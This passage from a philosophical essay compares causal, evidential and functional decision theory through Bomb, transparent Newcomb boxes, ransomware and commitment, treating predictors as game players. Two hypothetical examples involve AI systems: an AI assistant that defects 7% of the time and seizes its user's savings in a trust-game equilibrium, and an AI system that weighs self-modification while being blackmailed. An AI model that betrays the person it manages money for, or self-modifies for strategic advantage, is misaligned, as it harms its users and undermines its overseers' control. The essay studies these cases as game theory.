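The comparison leaves out an important difference, since the gambler can't take back the bet but the agent in Bomb can still go Right. Going Left would be a reasonable gamble if she found out about the bomb only after choosing. Demski can reply that an agent who would go Right on learning about the bomb nearly always has to pay $100. This is a strong argument for having the policy of going Left, but the critics already accept that the policy is worth having.

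MacAskill doubts that earlier probabilities are the right standard. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but finds on trying both that she prefers hummus. Avocado had the higher expected utility beforehand, but she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that the best policy beforehand was to eat whichever sandwich she turned out to like, so she should choose hummus on this standard too. This is a good answer, because the best policy beforehand differs from the best act afterwards only if what she would do after learning one thing affects how she fares in other cases, as it does when a predictor is involved.

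Another reply objects directly to Guaranteed Payoffs. A predictor offers an agent a coin toss in which she wins $2 or loses $1. The loser can refuse to pay, and the predictor will pay only if it predicted that the agent would pay if she lost. Once she has lost, she is certain that paying would cost her a dollar and gain her nothing, so under the principle she should refuse. But an agent who follows the principle never collects when she wins, while an agent who pays her losses gains 50 cents per toss on average. The example shows that following the principle can leave an agent poorer, but its defenders already accept that predictors can do this to rational people.

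Schwarz, like Gallow's Erica, points out that one can compare payoffs among people who face the same choice. Among people who are blackmailed, those who follow CDT do much better than those who follow FDT. An engineer designing a successful agent would also consider how rarely FDT agents are blackmailed, but Schwarz thinks this doesn't show that refusing to pay is rational.

### Does the case stipulate away the evidence?

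Some defenders object that nobody could have the beliefs that Bomb requires. For an agent who would go Left, the chance of seeing the bomb through an honest mistake by the predictor is 10⁻²⁴. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that someone has faked both the bomb and the note, a fake is 10¹⁵ times as likely as a mistake. A real person should therefore suspect a prank or a hallucination before she believes that the predictor has erred.

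*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* agrees that a real person should wonder whether she had gone mad, but notes that a thought experiment can fix what the agent believes. This seems fair, and such doubts wouldn't specifically support FDT anyway. CDT may also recommend Left if the bomb is almost certainly fake, and FDT may recommend Right if someone else might have planted a real bomb regardless of the forecast.

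### Going Left as keeping a commitment

The same post tries to reconcile the two sides by giving up the claim that going Left is rational. Everyone agrees that it would be wise to commit beforehand to refusing a blackmailer who predicts one's response. The post proposes making a general commitment now to do, in every situation, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who has made this commitment goes Left in Bomb\* out of loyalty to her past self, while accepting that Right would be the rational choice.

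Schwarz accepts the value of committing oneself beforehand, by which he means turning one's later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision.

The post relies on a weaker kind of commitment, like telling oneself in the evening to get up early and then doing it. A reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* doubts that people can bind themselves this way. Someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them, and can treat the resolution as advice. If that is right, the agent in front of the bomb still needs a reason to follow her earlier plan, so this kind of commitment does not settle the original disagreement.

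### What it changes to call the predictor counterfactual

EDT and FDT can both recommend Left when a straight predictor hides its forecast in closed boxes. A counterfactual predictor can reveal its forecast through what the agent sees, and her best act may then differ from the act her best policy requires. Calling the predictor counterfactual therefore helps explain why EDT and FDT disagree about Bomb. Specifying the prediction scenario also shows which versions of the problem threaten FDT, since FDT recommends Right when the predictor never considered how the agent would respond to the bomb.

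Neither step gives a reason to judge the policy rather than the act. In Bomb\*, both sides can agree on what Omega asked, how often it errs and what each policy costs, and still disagree about what to do. According to the essay on pragmatic FDT, the word "rational" can't settle this disagreement. A comment on the essay suggests there is no conflict, because CDT identifies the rational act and FDT the rational policy, and a rational policy can require an irrational act. This is consistent, but the agent in front of the bomb can take only one box. If she would take Right, she doesn't have the policy that the comment calls rational.

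The same conflict can arise without any predictor. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children, who knows that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather live miserably than not at all. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, although he already exists and his choice can't change that. Nobody predicted his choice, so the distinction between straight and counterfactual predictors doesn't affect whether he should follow this recommendation.

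## Treating the predictor as a player in a game

The essay on pragmatic FDT treats the disagreement over Bomb as an old one from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It argues that a counterfactual predictor is another player. After making its forecast, the predictor chooses a best response, the move that serves it best given what the agent would do. The essay adds that such a predictor can always be redescribed as an agent that maximises its own utility and behaves the same way.

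### The transparent boxes as a game

To write the transparent problem as a game, we have to give the predictor payoffs. The predictor moves first, and the agent sees what is in the large box before choosing.

| Large box | Agent takes | Agent gets | Predictor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | One box | $1,000,000 | +1 |
| Full | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | −1 |
| Empty | One box | $0 | 0 |
| Empty | Both boxes | $1,000 | 0 |

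Backward induction solves this game by starting from the last move. Whether the large box is full or empty, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor can work this out, so it expects −1 from filling the large box and 0 from leaving it empty. It therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The two players' plans form the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player does as well as possible, given the other's plan, from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

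Now suppose the agent can commit to a plan before the predictor moves, which makes her what game theorists call a Stackelberg leader and the predictor a follower. If she commits to taking one box when she sees it is full, the predictor scores +1 by filling it, but if she commits to taking both, the predictor does better to leave it empty. Each of her four policies then earns what it earned under the full-box rule with a perfect predictor, and the best of them earn $1,000,000.

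The predictor foresees her behaviour equally well in both calculations. The $999,000 difference comes entirely from her ability to commit.

### Bargaining and ransomware

The essay's first comparison is with the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. Suppose they are splitting $10 in whole dollars. By backward induction, the responder should accept $1, since that is better than nothing, so the proposer should offer no more. But real responders reject lopsided offers, so proposers learn to make fairer ones. A proposer who thinks "if I get greedy, they'll reject" is forecasting a response to an offer she may never make.

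The second comparison is with a ransomware attack. An attacker can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. Suppose losing the data would cost the company $10,000, and the attacker loses $50 in wasted effort and legal risk if it attacks and the company refuses to pay. Once the data is encrypted, the company does better to pay, so the attacker will attack if it expects payment. If it predicts a refusal, it expects to lose $50 and leaves the company alone.

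| | Ultimatum Game | Ransomware | Bomb | Transparent boxes, full-box rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the forecast | Proposer | Attacker | Predictor | Predictor |
| Prediction scenario | A greedy offer | Encrypted data | A bomb in Left | A full large box |
| Response that is costly at that point | Reject the offer | Refuse to pay | Go Left | Leave the $1,000 |
| Result of forecasting that response | A fairer offer | No attack | No bomb | A full large box |

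According to the essay, its only addition to Bomb is the attacker's cost when the company refuses. Without that cost, the attacker would have no reason to spare a company that won't pay. The attacker can also misjudge the company, but the same comparison of policies as in Bomb shows that refusing is cheaper for the company if this happens less than about 1% of the time.

The predictor in Bomb is always a follower because the problem fixes its rule, but a real attacker could commit first to attacking every company, whatever it forecasts. A company that knew this would do better to pay, so a policy of refusing protects the company only if the attacker remains a follower. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* illustrates the advantage of committing first with the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and one removes her steering wheel so that the other has to swerve.

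### The closed box is also a game

According to the essay, counterfactual predictors bring game theory into decision theory. But the standard problem is also possible to write as a game. Nicolas Macé suggests in an online discussion that any single-agent problem with a perfect predictor is a sequential game in which the predictor observes the agent's action and best-responds to it. In this game the agent is the leader, even though the predictor fills the box first.

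With the same scores as in the transparent game, the agent gets the same amounts when the large box is closed. If she commits to taking only the large box, the predictor fills it and she gets $1,000,000. If she can't commit, neither player sees the other's move before choosing. Taking both boxes is then better for her whatever the predictor does, so the predictor leaves the large box empty and she gets $1,000.

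According to Fourny (2014), two-boxers reason like firms in Cournot competition, an economic model in which each firm treats its rival's output as fixed when choosing its own. One-boxers reason like a Stackelberg leader, who expects the rival to react. The comparison describes the disagreement well, but it doesn't show which model the agent should use when the predictor has already acted.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games where one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice expects it to defect, so she keeps her money in the bank.

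Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, so that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate it and learn what it will do. The assistant can't react to being simulated. In one equilibrium, it defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If someone paid Alice more than the simulation cost her, she would always simulate, and Bobble would become a Stackelberg leader.

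Kovařík and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker can be seen as variants of this trust game. In Newcomb's problem, filling the large box corresponds to trusting Bobble, and taking both boxes corresponds to defecting. But they point out that the predictor in Newcomb's problem usually isn't strategic. It always simulates and responds in the same way, while Alice decides whether simulating is worth the price.

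Their results also show that being predictable can help or hurt. In trust games, if simulation uses few enough resources, it allows an equilibrium that is better for both players. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. They compare the Adversarial Offer to zero-sum games. In another example, the simulator would get 2 and the other player 1 without simulation. Once simulation is possible, the other player can commit to a move that reverses these payoffs, so being able to predict her makes the simulator worse off.

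In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, an anonymous correspondent suggests that game theorists would get Newcomb-style problems right once someone stated them precisely. Soares disagrees, arguing that when game theorists assume that all players know each other to be rational, they are more or less assuming that everyone uses CDT. They therefore recommend defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where two FDT agents who knew each other's theory would cooperate.

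The same assumption affects the transparent boxes. Backward induction gave $1,000 because we had the agent compare her two acts while holding the box's contents fixed, as CDT requires. If an FDT agent makes the last move, she takes only that box when she sees it is full, so a predictor that reasons backward from her choice fills it. We can't use backward induction to decide which choice is rational at the last step, because we need that answer before we can start.

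### Threats and promises

Both versions are games, but making the boxes transparent changes the agent's position. The predictor's move then determines which of two decisions she faces, whereas with a closed box she faces the same decision whatever the predictor does. Her plan for the transparent version therefore includes a response to a situation that may never arise, as a threat or a promise does.

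*Credible commitments*, a text on deterrence, defines a threat as a pledge to penalize an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward one who complies. Making a threat leaves a person worse off if it fails, whereas making a promise does so if it succeeds. Both of the essay's comparisons involve threats. Refusing to pay a ransom hurts the person who refuses only if the attacker attacks anyway. But under the full-box rule, the agent in effect promises to leave the $1,000, and she has to keep that promise whenever the predictor fills the box.

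This weakens the essay's defence of walking into a bomb, which is that the harmful case almost never happens. An FDT agent facing the transparent boxes gives up $1,000 in nearly every game.

Promises also need more support than threats. Suppose the company plans to refuse and a perfect attacker leaves it alone. Neither can gain by changing only its own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It isn't subgame-perfect, because the company would do better to pay if an attack came. The agent's promise to take one box, by contrast, isn't part of any Nash equilibrium, because if the predictor fills the box, she can gain $1,000 by taking both boxes instead.

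The threat loses this advantage if there is a small chance of error. If the attacker sometimes attacks a company it meant to spare, planning to pay is better for the company than planning to refuse, as long as the attacker's behaviour stays the same. The company then has to be able to commit to refusing, just as the agent has to be able to commit to taking one box.

In backward induction, players have to consider situations that they would never reach if everyone behaved rationally. The philosopher Ben Levinstein compares this to XOR Blackmail in a note on Soares's discussion of the problem in the MIRI exchange. To predict the homeowner's response, the predictor has to imagine her receiving a letter that it may never send. Soares says that forcing a contradiction in such an imagined case "never works, but it always would've worked". He means that a disposition to refuse can affect what the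 predictor does, even if the agent never gets to act on it.

According to Collins, a commitment has to be observable and irreversible to be effective. A good predictor can see what the agent is disposed to do without her announcing it. But the predictor doesn't bind her, so she can still take both boxes when she sees the full one.

Schwarz proposes making threats credible by changing what the agent cares about. In his example, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy is considering blackmail. If Donald is so proud that he would rather expose them both than give in, refusing is rational even under CDT, and Stormy has no reason to threaten him. The same method would work for the transparent boxes if the agent disliked taking the $1,000 more than they valued having it. In the last row of the backward-induction argument, one-boxing would then be the better choice on seeing a full box,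 so the predictor would fill it.

Schwarz would not bother to give an agent this scruple. For our world, he would design a CDT agent that cares about other people, and he accepts that it would take both boxes. He thinks Newcomb's problem practically never arises, while blackmail and prisoner's dilemmas have real counterparts. This is a good reply to the claim that evolution or a sensible engineer would favour FDT, but it doesn't settle what an agent who lacks the right feelings should do in Newcomb's problem.

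### Do the invented preferences change the problem?

The scores of +1, −1 and 0 were chosen to reproduce the full-box rule, and other scores reproduce other rules. For the empty-box rule, the predictor could get 0 for filling the large box. If it leaves the box empty, it could get +1 when the agent takes both boxes and −1 when she takes only the large one. This predictor resembles the ransomware attacker, and taking the $1,000 corresponds to paying the ransom.

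The real-choice rule becomes a game if the predictor scores +1 when the contents match the agent's choice and 0 otherwise. The rebel then no longer makes the problem inconsistent, because the game allows the predictor to fail. It scores 0 against her whatever it does, so every option is a best response.

The essay's claim that such a rewriting is always possible is too strong, however. Consider a predictor that fills the large box if and only if the agent would make the same choice on seeing it full as on seeing it empty. Let F₁ and F₂ be the predictor's scores when the box is full and the agent takes one box or both, and let E₁ and E₂ be its scores when the box is empty. The rule requires:

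- F₁ > E₁, so that it fills the box for someone who always takes one
- E₁ > F₂, so that it leaves the box empty for the rebel
- F₂ > E₂, so that it fills the box for someone who always takes both
- E₂ > F₁, so that it leaves the box empty for the conformist

Together these require F₁ to be greater than itself, so no preferences about what actually happens can produce this rule. Saying that the predictor cares about choices the agent never makes only restates the rule as a preference. When another participant in the online discussion raised a similar doubt, Macé agreed that a predictor's behaviour might not fit utility maximisation under any beliefs. He thinks game theory can still help when it makes sense to see the predictor as an agent, which is a more defensible claim than the essay's.

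Even when suitable preferences exist for the predictor, their exact values can matter. Suppose the agent can commit to letting a weighted coin decide her choice when she sees a full box, and the predictor can foresee the odds but not the result. If the predictor gains 1 point when she takes one box and loses 1 point when she takes both, it fills the box as long as she is more than 50% likely to take one. She can therefore take both nearly half the time and expect almost $1,000,500. If the predictor instead lost 9 points when she took both, she would have to be more than 90% likely to take one for it to fill the box, and would expect at most about $1,000,100. The usual statement of the problem gives no reason to prefer either score.

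Kovařík and colleagues avoid this issue by assuming that a simulation reveals the result of any randomisation. Such a predictor fills the box only when the coin toss will lead the agent to take one box, so she gains nothing by tossing the coin. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops the assumption and distinguishes a robot's overall strategy from the action it happens to take.

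A predictor with preferences may also decide that forecasting isn't worth the effort. Suppose it can fill the box blindly, leave it empty, or pay 0.01 points to simulate an agent who has to settle her plan without knowing whether it will do so. Let b be the probability that it fills the box blindly, and let q be the probability that she plans to take both on seeing it full. As in the trust game, each player has to make the other indifferent:

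Predictor: 1 − 2q = (1 − q) − 0.01, so q = 0.01

Agent: $1,000,000 = b × $1,001,000 + (1 − b) × $1,000, so b = 0.999

The predictor therefore runs a simulation in only one game out of a thousand. It is still right about 99% of the time, because 99% of agents plan to take one box. But an agent who plans to take both has a 99.9% chance of finding the million. Someone who knew only the predictor's overall record might mistake this for an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

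Giving the predictor a motive can also change how people judge the problem. Most people dislike extortion and want to discourage it, which may make refusing to pay a ransom seem more reasonable than going Left. In Bomb, MacAskill's predictor is dead and makes no demand, so there is nobody to deter. The ransomware case shows why a policy of refusing can be beneficial, but people who approve of refusing there might be responding to features that Bomb lacks.

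Chance is easier to add, because game theorists represent a coin toss as a move by an extra player, called Nature, who has no preferences. In counterfactual mugging, Nature tosses the coin, then the agent chooses whether to pay $100 on tails and Omega chooses whether to pay $10,000 on heads. If Omega only wants money, it keeps the $10,000, because after heads the agent can do nothing to benefit Omega. Omega also loses money by making the offer to an agent who would pay, since it gives away an average of $5,000 per game and collects an average of $50.

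Omega's payment is a best response only if we assume that Omega wants to reward people for what they would have done on tails, which again turns its rule into a preference. Calling Omega a player therefore explains little about counterfactual mugging. The calculation that favours committing to pay still works, since it requires only that Omega follow its rule.

### A separate theory of commitment

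In *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, Elias Schmied proposes that decision theory study which choices are rational, and that a separate field called commitment theory study which choices it would have been good to commit to. In the transparent-boxes problem, decision theory would recommend taking both boxes, and commitment theory would recommend having committed to taking one.

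Wei Dai objects to giving up the word "rational". He thinks it is too early to accept that we should make our future selves irrational, because there might be a more elegant account on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied replies that one could instead say rationality has two facets, and that people already separate how acts relate to outcomes from whether to judge by earlier beliefs. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, although the two facets would still conflict when an agent faces a full box.

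Another reader thinks that, under this proposal, FDT adds little to classical decision theory. Classical decision theory already recommends choosing the best algorithm if the choice is which algorithm to follow. On this reader's view, FDT was philosophically interesting only for its claim that we are required to treat decisions as choices of algorithm. Schmied agrees that FDT includes this further claim, but thinks that it doesn't matter much in practice.

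Yudkowsky disagrees that the two give the same advice. A CDT agent that makes Schmied's general commitment counts only the commitment's later effects. It becomes what he calls "Son-of-CDT", which cooperates with predictors that examine it after the commitment but not with those that examined it earlier. He says such an agent loses every race to commit first.

A blackmail case from the MIRI exchange shows how this could be expensive. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The system can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. Before the researcher decides, the system can modify itself, but a CDT system sees no benefit in committing to refuse, because the researcher is relying on its original code. The researcher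 foresees this and releases the virus, and the system pays. An FDT system would refuse to pay, so the researcher would not release the virus.

Schmied answers that people almost never face such a problem, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough to tell whether they would make the general commitment or adopt FDT. This is plausible for people, but the theoretical difference remains, and the answer wouldn't apply to a program whose earlier code someone else has kept.

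The most direct objection is that the original question is about an agent who has made no commitment. Collins defines a strategic move as one that changes the game, typically by adding an earlier stage. Letting the agent commit before the predictor acts adds such a stage, so the $1,000,000 she earns is the value of the new game. Someone who first meets the transparent boxes after the predictor has acted can't play that new game, and her inability to commit is part of what makes the problem hard.

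Some readers also doubt that they could keep such a general commitment. One would pay a few hundred dollars because an earlier self would have wanted it, but would not burn to death for that reason. Soares is more confident about himself. He says he can act as he would have committed to act, and compares this to keeping a New Year's resolution. A person who breaks her diet today can expect her future selves to reason the same way and break it too, so she has a reason to keep to it now. He thinks someone who finds the extra $1,000 too tempting may just lack the willpower to follow the correct theory.

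The dieter's resolution is a weaker precedent than it seems, because keeping to a diet today can still affect the dieter's health and habits, whereas leaving the $1,000 in front of a full box has no later benefit. Soares's reply shows that a person might be able to leave the money, but we must already accept that she ought to leave it before we can call her weak-willed for taking it.
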